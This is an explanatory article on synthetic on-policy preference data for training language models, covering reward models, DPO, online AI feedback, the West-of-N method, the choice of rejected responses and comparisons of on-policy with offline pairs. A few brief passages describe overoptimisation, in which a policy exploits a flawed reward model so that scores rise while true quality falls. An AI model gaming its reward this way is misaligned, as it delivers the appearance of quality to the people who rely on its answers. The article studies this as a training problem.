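# Synthetic on-policy preference data: whether it helps stronger language models more, and where self-generated reward stops helping

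## Preference pairs, reward models and three meanings of "scale"

Large language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, and developers then train them further to give useful, correct and safe answers. Much of this later training uses preference pairs, in which a labeller has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In synthetic preference data, a model, rather than a person, provides the labels and usually the responses too. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and data are on-policy when the current version of the policy generated the responses.

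Such data are cheap, and only the computing budget limits how much a model can produce. So it matters whether they keep helping as models get stronger. A stronger model writes better responses and is usually a better judge of them, but it also starts closer to the top of whatever scale is used to measure it. To tell which effect is larger, we need to know how a pair changes a model, where the pair came from, and what counts as a benefit.

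### From a pair to a training signal

The standard account assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a labeller picks the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second responses, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers the first.

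Suppose the two responses score 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so labellers should pick the first response roughly 69 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability the same, because it depends only on the gap. The gap can also be calculated from the probability. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative Reward Models* that the gap equals the log-odds of the preference, so a judge that picks the first response 90% of the time implies a gap of $\ln 9$, about 2.2. A trainer can therefore use the probabilities of a prompted language model instead of a trained scorer.

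The trained scorer is a reward model: a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Its training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In the example the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.17 if the labeller chose the other. A mislabelled pair therefore costs the model most where its scores were already right, and training then pulls those scores in the wrong direction. This is how label noise, the share of pairs with the worse response marked as better, does its damage.

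Reinforcement learning then trains the policy $\pi$ to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

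Their own contribution, DPO, removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

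$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.8, as in the example, requires multiplying the odds of chosen against rejected by $e^8$, or about 3,000. This change is spread over a few hundred words, so it is small at each word.

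### Who writes and who labels

The mathematics does not specify where the responses and labels come from. In early reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote the pairs and people labelled them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced part of the human labelling with labels from a language model. The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. A second language model received the pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles, and its probabilities for the two options became the label. The team mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

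Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because evaluators were told to prefer engaged answers over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues also used the same model to write the pairs and to start the reinforcement learning. They suspected that a reward model works better on responses like those it was trained on, but did not test this.

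A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly. The team trained the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models to summarise Reddit posts, once with human labels and once with labels from the largest PaLM 2. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to its supervised starting point 71% of the time and the human-labelled one 73% of the time, and had no preference between the two. When the team used a labeller the same size as the policy, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the win rate fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much worse labels did surprisingly little harm, at least on this task. For helpful dialogue, the team used the starting checkpoint to score the policy's responses, and the trained policy had a 66% win rate over that checkpoint.

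*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced online AI feedback, in which a larger model labels pairs that the policy has just written. With that addition, the main methods fit into a grid.

| Writer of the responses | Person labels | Stronger model labels | Same model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Fresh human labels for each version of the model | Online AI feedback (Guo and colleagues) | Self-rewarding training; own checkpoint as scorer (Lee and colleagues) |
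| Older policy | Classic RLHF reward model | AI labels on a batch from before training | Harm labels in Constitutional AI (a near case) |
| Other models | Reused public datasets | AI labels on public datasets | Same-size labeller of Lee and colleagues (a near case) |
| People | Demonstrations, mostly for supervised training | Rare | Rare |

In self-judging proper, the policy, or a frozen copy of it, labels its own responses. In the near cases, the labeller was a different but closely related model. The bottom row has few entries because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

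On-policy data and self-judged data are easy to confuse because the best-known methods use data that is both. Moving up the grid makes the responses fresher and moving left changes the judge, so an experiment that does both at once can't show which change caused a gain.

AI labels became the default mainly because they are cheaper. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI label costs less than a cent. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, buying more AI labels helps less than one would expect from the price, because averaging over many pairs reduces random errors but not a shared bias. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

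### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Offline DPO collects all its preference pairs before training starts. Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches this can cause. The pairs may come from a different model and so differ from the policy's outputs from the start. Even if the policy generated the pairs, its outputs move away from them with every update. Online DPO addresses both mismatches by repeating four steps: sampling a prompt, sampling two responses from the current policy, having a judge pick one, and taking a DPO step on that pair. The judge compares the responses in both orders and the two results are averaged, because language models tend to favour responses in a particular position.

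In the summarisation test, offline DPO improved at first and then fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%; the rest were ties. The gap is large, but the training data differed in the source of both the responses and the labels. The offline model learned from human labels on old responses, and the online model learned from a large model's labels on new ones.

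Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a cleaner test on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They kept the source of the labels fixed and varied only $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and offline training never refreshes that model. On open-ended instructions, with a separate reward model as judge, the model's score on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO and to 83.1% with online DPO. On the Math500 problem set, where an answer checker labeled the responses, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% offline and 58.7% online. Refreshing every 100 steps did just as well there (58.9%), so the pairs need to be recent but don't have to come from the latest version of the model. On open-ended instructions,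 training with the same interval was too unstable to use.

Online training does not always beat offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's score on Danish tasks by roughly 0.6 over the baseline and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* suggests that a policy is prone to exploit an external reward model when it trains against the model's live scores. This explanation is incomplete, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and found that online training won easily. How well the reward model fits the language and task may matter more than whether it is external, though neither experiment tests this.

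Reward models can have a similar mismatch. Developers usually report a reward model's static accuracy, meaning how often it picks the right response on a fixed test set, but during training it has to score whatever the policy now writes. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) stress this in *West-of-N*, where they argue for training reward models on the policy's own responses. Fresh pairs do not solve the problem if the reward model that labels them was trained on old ones. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". When they took scores directly from the prompted labeller instead of using a reward model, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced with the same labeller's reward model. Some of that gain may come from avoiding staleness and some from not distilling the labeller's judgement into a second model. If training against a flawed judge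 continues long enough, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

### What "does it scale?" can mean

When people ask whether preference training scales, they may mean at least three things: whether more pairs help, whether more rounds help, or whether a stronger model gains more.

Adding more pairs from a fixed source seems to stop helping quickly. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that policies improved early in reinforcement learning and then barely moved as more data came in, even though the reward kept climbing. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped, but going from 8 to 16 added little. Reward models did improve with more training data, especially with more varied prompts. In a recipe described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising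 the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% even made overall performance noticeably worse.

A round means sampling new responses from the updated policy, labelling them and training again. Collecting ten thousand pairs over ten rounds instead of in one batch yields the same amount of data, but lets the policy learn from mistakes it makes after earlier updates. If the policy judges its own responses, the judge may also get better or worse between rounds.

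Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters with a reward model of fixed size, and the larger policies gained less. This result may not carry over to self-judging, where the judge grows with the policy. A larger judge may help, since both Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that labelling accuracy rose with model size. Neither kind of experiment can show whether accuracy rises fast enough to make up for larger policies having less room to improve, because each varies the size of only the policy or only the judge.

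### Counting the benefit

The answer also depends on how the gain is measured. In an invented example, a small model scores 40 on a maths test, reaches 50 after training on its own labels, and would reach 60 with oracle labels (labels taken from the answer key). A large model goes from 80 to 86, and would reach 88 with oracle labels. The small model gains more points, 10 compared with 6, but the large model achieves a larger share of the gain that oracle labels would give, 75% compared with 50%. Someone could honestly use these results to report that self-labelling works better for weak models or that it works better for strong ones.

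Win rate over the model's own starting point is the usual measure for open-ended writing, where there is no answer key. It measures how often the trained model's response beats the original model's, but not by how much, so a slight improvement to every answer can produce a very high win rate. Because each model is compared with its own earlier version, a 70% win rate for a small model may not represent the same improvement as 70% for a large one. Lee and colleagues had evaluators rank responses without ties, so 50% means no difference. Guo and colleagues allowed ties, so their percentages can't be read the same way.

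The oracle share comes closest to measuring label quality, but it requires known answers. Where there are none, human labels can replace them, though the share is then somewhat less meaningful. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, AI labels raised the win rate to 21 points above an even split and human labels raised it to 23 points above, a share of about 91%. But human annotators of such summaries agree with one another only 73% to 77% of the time, so the 91% is relative to fallible labellers, and the gain from perfect labels is unknown.

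## West-of-N: a reward model trained on its own best and worst picks

West-of-N, a method that Pace and colleagues developed at Google, uses a preference model to rank many of the policy's responses to each prompt, then trains a new reward model on pairs made of only the best and worst responses. The method relies on the fact that a preference model that often errs on two similar responses will rarely confuse a very good one with a very bad one. The name is short for "best-of-N plus worst-of-N". The policy writes all the new responses, but the training signal is only partly self-generated, because the preference model starts from pairs labelled by an outside source, usually people.

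### How the method picks a pair

The procedure needs a set of labelled pairs and some further prompts without labels.

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs. It reads two responses side by side and outputs $P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that the first is better.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample $N$ responses from the policy.
3. Keep the two responses on which the base model is most confident, and discard the rest:

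$$(y_c, y_r) = \arg\max_{y_i,\, y_j} P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

4. Optionally, drop the pairs with the lowest confidence, or those that the policy was least likely to write.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of the original pairs and the new ones.

Comparing every pair of the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so Pace and colleagues run an elimination tournament. They first compare the responses in 32 random pairs. Winners then meet winners and losers meet losers until one winner and one loser remain. This takes 94 comparisons and approximately identifies the best and worst responses.

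The base model in step 1 (the teacher) only compares responses, while the new model in step 5 (the student) scores each response separately, as reinforcement learning requires. Comparing tends to be more accurate because the teacher doesn't have to fit all its preferences onto a single scale. Some of the student's improvement could therefore come from copying a more accurate kind of model.

### Results on Reddit summaries

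The main experiment used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, as both policy and reward model. The team trained the base model on half of the human preference pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. They took unlabelled prompts from the other half and sampled 64 summaries for each prompt.

The team measured static accuracy on held-out human pairs and a best-of-64 win rate. For the win rate, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of 64 samples from the starting policy, and a separate, smaller T5 model trained on the held-out human pairs compared that pick with a single ordinary sample.

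| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Same, plus two random samples per prompt (plain self-training) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Same, plus best against a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Same, plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 90.4% |
| All the human pairs | 71.6% | 89.7% |

Plain self-training slightly hurt performance. West-of-N improved both measures and did a little better than the human labels it replaced. The human pairs contain summaries that the policy did not write, so part of that advantage may come from using on-policy responses rather than from better labels.

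The gain carried over to reinforcement learning, where the trained policy's win rate over its starting point rose from 82.2% to 85.1%. The gains were smaller when Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rater, with win rates rising from 72.8% to 75.0% for best-of-64 and from 69.2% to 70.9% after reinforcement learning. With 1,000 test prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so GPT-4's ratings of this one dataset are not enough on their own to show that West-of-N helps.

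The student reached 72.5% on the human pairs, the same score as its teacher, so its gain may partly come from catching up with the teacher. That can't fully explain the gain, because labels on random pairs made the student worse. The student seems to learn from the teacher only when the responses in a pair differ enough in quality.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.7% for helpfulness and from 70.2% to 72.3% for harmlessness. The method also helped Gemma 2B (2 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback, a set of conversational prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. The two models differed in training data as well as size, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a larger model gains more.

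Keeping only the most confident pairs further improved both accuracy on human data and best-of-64 picks. Dropping the pairs that the policy was least likely to write gave lower accuracy on human data but better best-of-64 picks. Earlier work had found that filtering human labels by confidence does harm. Pace and colleagues suggest the results differ because a person's label on a close pair still carries information about what people want, while a model's label is mostly a guess.

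### Better judges gain more, and a second round

The team repeated the summarisation experiment with less reliable starting data. In one version, a PaLM 2 model labelled the pairs. In another, the model wrote both responses itself. One prompt asked for, say, a "coherent" summary and the other for an "incoherent" one, and the response to the "coherent" prompt automatically counted as better.

| Starting data | Accuracy before and after | Best-of-64 win rate before and after |
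|---|---|---|
| Pairs from contrasting prompts | 60.3% → 61.1% | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| AI labels | 68.6% → 69.9% | 83.0% → 86.2% |
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% → 72.5% | 86.1% → 90.4% |

(The paper gives the last baseline as 85.2% in one place and 86.1% in another, so the gain is somewhere between 4.3 and 5.2 points.)

Judges that started out more accurate generally gained more. With the two dialogue datasets included, the accuracy gains, ordered from lowest to highest starting accuracy, are 0.8, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1 and 1.6 points. Since a stronger model is usually a better judge, this supports one half of the case that stronger models benefit more. The support is indirect because all five judges were the same size and differed only in their training data, and the policy did not get stronger along with the judge.

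Pace and colleagues then ran a second round. They generated new summaries with the policy, now improved by reinforcement learning, used the first-round reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained a new reward model on those pairs. Accuracy on human pairs fell from 72.5% in the first round to 71.5% in the second, but the best-of-64 win rate rose from 90.4% to 91.2%, and from 75.0% to 80.8% as rated by GPT-4.

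So static accuracy fell even as the reward model got better at its intended use. A likely reason is that the second-round pairs came from a better policy and trained the model to distinguish between good summaries, which is rarely necessary for ranking the older human pairs. A team that used accuracy on human pairs to decide when to stop would have stopped too early. Because this was a single extra round and human pairs made up half the training mix each time, it is weak evidence about what happens over many rounds or without human data.

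### What the guarantee requires

Pace and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows, a West-of-N pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the judge's largest error. The proof is short. Let $P^*$ be the true preference probability, and assume that $|P_\theta - P^*| \le \epsilon$ for every prompt and every pair. Call the selected pair $(b, w)$, and let $(u, v)$ be any other pair from the same $N$ responses. Then

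$$P^*(b \succ w) \;\ge\; P_\theta(b \succ w) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(u \succ v) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(u \succ v) - 2\epsilon$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the judge was at least as confident about $(b, w)$ as about any other pair. For any $N$, the selected pair is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ less clear-cut than the clearest pair in the batch. As $N$ grows, the batch eventually contains the clearest pair the policy can produce. If the true preference on that pair is certain, $P^*(u \succ v) = 1$ and the result follows. A judge that is never off by more than 0.05 would label at least 90% of such pairs correctly.

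The proof assumes that there is a pair of responses in which one is certain to be preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite gap in reward makes a preference certain. If the rewards of the policy's best and worst responses differ by 2, the best is preferred with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, and the guarantee drops to $0.88 - 2\epsilon$. The drop is small for a weak policy, because it sometimes writes a terrible response and the gap is then large. A strong policy may never write one, so its guarantee may drop further.

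The condition on the judge's error is far more demanding, because it covers every pair. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs and puts no limit on the largest error. Suppose a judge is excellent except that it overrates summaries with a confident opening line, and on one such pair it gives a probability of 0.95 where the truth is 0.05. Then $\epsilon$ is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is worthless, since it is already no better than a coin flip at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Selection tends to surface such errors, because a response that the judge badly overrates has a good chance of ranking first out of 64. Pace and colleagues raise this risk and expect label quality to fall at some large $N$, although they saw no decline up to 64.

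### A worked example with random, heavy-tailed and systematic errors

If the guarantee is so fragile, why did the method work? A simple model helps. Suppose the true quality of a response follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge sees that quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. For two random responses, the judge's label is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

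which is 75% for $s = 1$ and about 65% for $s = 2$.

Let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest judged scores among $N$ responses, in standard deviations of the judged score. Part of that gap is due to chance, so the expected gap in true quality is smaller, $R/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The label is right with probability $\Phi\big(R/(s\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and its argument is the expected gap divided by its standard deviation. $R$ averages 1.13 for two responses and 4.69 for 64. Averaging the probability over the possible values of $R$ gives the following label accuracies.

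| Responses per prompt | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 16 | 99% | 89% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 95% |

Even the poor judge, which is wrong on more than a third of ordinary pairs, mislabels only one best-and-worst pair in twenty at $N = 64$. The T5 teacher's accuracy of 72.5% corresponds to $s$ of about 1.2, which would put its accuracy on best-and-worst pairs above 99%. When Pace and colleagues had GPT-4 check the labels, accuracy also rose with $N$. The theorem does not explain why nearly all the labels are right, because normal errors have no upper limit, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the guarantee is empty.

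Cleaner labels don't explain everything, and which responses are paired evidently matters too. With $s = 1$, pairing the best of 64 responses with a random one gives about 91% correct labels, compared with 75% for random pairs. Yet the reward model trained on best-against-random pairs had the lowest accuracy of all on human data, 69.5%.

The distribution of the errors also matters a lot. Suppose they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, with a spread chosen so that the judge still labels 75% of random pairs correctly, as it does with $s = 1$. The top-scored of 64 responses is now usually one with a huge positive error, and the bottom is one with a huge negative error, so their scores are only weakly related to quality. Label accuracy for the best and worst of 64 is only about 64%, and it approaches 50% as $N$ grows. Real judges are unlikely to be this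 bad, but accuracy on random pairs can't rule it out.

Systematic errors do harm in a different way, because the reward model can learn them. Suppose again that $s = 1$, but that the whole error comes from the length of the response, which raises the judge's score and is unrelated to quality. As before, 99.9% of the labels are right, but in a typical pair the chosen response is now about 3.3 standard deviations better than the rejected one and also about 3.3 standard deviations longer. A reward model trained on these pairs has no way to separate the two differences, so it will give length as much weight as the judge did and, like the judge, will be right on 75% of random pairs. If the errors had been unpredictable noise, the reward model could have learned quality alone and become more accurate than the judge. A model's preference for its own style of writing would be a systematic error of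 this kind.

On the three human datasets, the students scored within about a point of their teachers (72.5% against 72.5%, 66.7% against 66.9%, and 72.3% against 71.4%), as one would expect if they had inherited the teachers' errors. But the scores don't prove that they did. Human annotators of Reddit summaries agree with one another hardly more often than that, so even a perfect reward model could not have scored much higher on that dataset.

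### Why the worst response can be a bad choice for DPO

West-of-N trains a reward model on its pairs, whereas DPO trains the policy on them directly, and using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one can then hurt performance. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) paired the highest-scored and lowest-scored of $N$ responses from the policy, as judged by an external reward model, and found that the trained model's performance declined as $N$ grew. Improving the chosen response kept helping, so the decline came from the rejected one. Rejected responses worked best when they scored about two standard deviations below the average. The paper's remedy is to take the chosen response from all $N$ samples but the rejected one from a random five.

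These findings roughly match what normally distributed scores would give. On average, the lowest of 20 responses would lie 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, close to the recommended position, and the lowest of 400 would lie about 3 below. But the lowest of five would lie only 1.2 below. Either real scores have a longer lower tail than the normal distribution, or the exact position matters less than staying away from the extreme.

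The DPO loss suggests a reason why the extreme hurts. It depends on the logarithms of two probabilities, so halving the rejected response's probability reduces the loss as much as doubling the chosen one's. The chosen response's probability can't exceed 1, but the rejected one's can be halved indefinitely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is near zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. Both probabilities can therefore fall together, which shifts probability to responses outside the training data. The policy would hardly ever write a response from the far bottom of a very large sample anyway, so making it even less likely teaches the policy little and may still disturb the rest of the distribution. This link between the two papers is plausible, but neither tests it directly. A reward model avoids this problem because it assigns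 scores to responses, not probabilities.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the rejected response makes little difference. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five responses per prompt, mostly written by other models and ranked by an outside reward model. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the best response always chosen, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.5 when the worst response was rejected and between 33.6 and 34.5 when one of the other three was. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one from second-lowest to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones identical added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another.

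There is a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare, they give almost the same ratio for the responses the policy is likely to produce after training. Replacing a clearly bad rejected response with a worse one therefore changes little.

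The two sets of results are compatible because Pan and colleagues never used more than five candidates, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends the worst of five as the rejected response. For DPO, then, sampling more responses seems to help mainly by improving the chosen response.

### How many responses to sample

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, asked what a reward model learns from such pairs if the labels contain no errors at all. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that are no better than $y$. When the rejected response is an independent random sample, the learned reward gap between two responses is approximately

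$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

plus a term that stays bounded as $N$ grows. Take a response that beats 90% of the policy's output and one that beats 50%. The main term is 2.4 for $N = 4$ and 9.4 for $N = 16$. Wider gaps make the ranking easier to learn from few pairs, because a larger estimation error is needed to reverse it. When the rejected response is the worst of $N$, the gaps grow faster still.

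However, the pairs cover fewer comparisons as $N$ grows. Best-against-random pairs increasingly compare one top response with everything else, while best-against-worst pairs approach a single comparison between top and bottom. The reward model then gets very little information about how middling responses rank against each other. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that $N$ should be large for small datasets and small for large ones.

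Their experiments partly support this. On synthetic data with 16 possible responses, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values once there were 8,192 pairs, and it was up to 10 points better than $N = 8$ at 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger $N$ helped when pairs were few, and small $N$ caught up but never did better. Using 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, which needed half as many generated responses.

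Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise a small $N$ when a model does the labelling, because labels are then cheap. This seems to contradict the Reddit results, where $N = 2$ did harm and $N = 64$ helped, because their analysis assumes a judge without errors. With a real judge, perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong at $N = 2$, and if the errors are systematic, collecting more pairs won't average them away. So for self-labelled data, the case for a fairly large $N$ is stronger than their rule implies, at least for training reward models and as long as the judge has no heavy tail of errors.

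They also identify a difficulty that grows as the policy gets stronger. The learned gap between two responses depends on how much of the policy's output falls between them in quality. If a model solves nearly every maths problem, few of its samples are plausible near-misses, so a reward model trained on them has few examples from which to learn to tell a near-miss from a correct solution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the generator's responses already clustered around the typical score of a correct answer, and shifting more of them towards the top lowered the reward model's accuracy. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy. A stronger policy may therefore have a more accurate judge but supply it with less useful pairs.

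## On-policy pairs compared with older, stronger-model and human pairs

When a reward model labels fresh responses from the policy, the labels add no information about what people want beyond what was in the reward model's own training pairs. Offline DPO could use those pairs directly, yet sampling from the current policy usually produces a better model, probably because a training step mostly changes responses the policy already gives. If so, the advantage should depend on how much the policy still has to change, and pairs from other models should sometimes work just as well.

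### Why a policy learns more from its own responses

A hypothetical policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, makes one typical mistake 30% of the time and gives various other answers the remaining 65%. It has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so a DPO step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. If the correct answer is chosen over the typical mistake and each score moves by 1, the weights become $0.05e = 0.136$ for the correct answer, $0.30/e = 0.110$ for the mistake and 0.65 for everything else. After rescaling, the policy is right 15% of the time and makes the mistake 12% of the time.

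Now suppose two other models wrote the pair, and the policy would give each answer only once in a million tries. The same step raises the chosen answer to about 2.7 in a million and lowers the rejected one to 0.4 in a million. Users wouldn't notice the change, because the policy almost never made the mistake that the step corrected. Pairs from other models still help, though less directly, because a real network has no separate score for each response, so training on these pairs also shifts the probabilities of similar responses.

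The other part of the explanation is coverage, meaning whether the data include the kinds of response the policy may end up giving. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference training in these terms. A small example shows the problem. A policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and C is terrible. The fixed pairs only compare A with B, and A always wins. Here are two policies that training could produce:

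| | A | B | C | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Second policy | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

Both policies make A about 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, although the second policy is useless. The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish them, but the DPO loss only uses the probabilities of responses in the dataset. With online sampling, the second policy would produce C almost every time, and any reasonable judge would mark C down. Offline training therefore needs data on every response the policy might drift towards, while online training collects that data as the policy drifts.

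### Controlled comparisons from 2024

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh sampling matters. They varied how many responses the policy generated before each refresh, from 64 to 256, and kept the size of each training step fixed. They made the reward depend only on response length so that they would know its true value exactly.

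In one version, shorter responses were always better, so the starting policy rarely wrote the best ones. Fresher samples then led to faster learning and a better final policy. In another version, the ideal length was the dataset's average, which the policy already produced often, and freshness made almost no difference. A third version truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data so that the data overlapped little with the policy's output. Fresher samples helped more here than in the first version. They also gave higher reward on ordinary instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

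The same experiments tested the effect of sampling separately from that of the "negative gradient", the part of the loss that makes rejected responses less likely. On fixed data, DPO beat training that only imitated the chosen responses, except where good responses were already common. Online DPO, which combines fresh samples with the negative gradient, learned fastest and performed best in the end when the policy had to change a lot. If stronger models already give mostly good responses, these results suggest that fresh sampling should matter less for them, at least on tasks that are easy for them.

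Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated what causes the online advantage. They relabelled four preference datasets using an 11-billion-parameter T5 model in place of human judges. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label fresh samples. Both policies used the same loss, IPO, which is closely related to DPO. At equal KL distance from the starting policy, online training generally did better on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. Both policies eventually got worse with further training.

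The team then changed the offline data to see what would close the gap.

| Pairs for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| All pairs from a complete online run, in random order | Little better than the original pairs, except on Chat Arena conversations |
| Two responses from the final online policy | Low win rate, only slightly above the starting policy |
| One response from an early online policy, one from the final one | Little better than two from the final policy |
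| One response from the starting policy, one from an early online policy | About as good as the original pairs |

The first row is surprising because those pairs include everything the online policy was trained on, and in their original order they would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, the policy gets many pairs long before or after they are relevant to its current behaviour. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that pairs only need to be fairly recent.

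The second row is relevant to learning from stronger models, because the starting policy gained little from the final online policy's responses even though they were much better than its own. Training helped most when at least one response in each pair was close to what the policy itself would write. In terms of the earlier example, training on two excellent responses that the policy is unlikely to write mostly changes probabilities that are close to zero.

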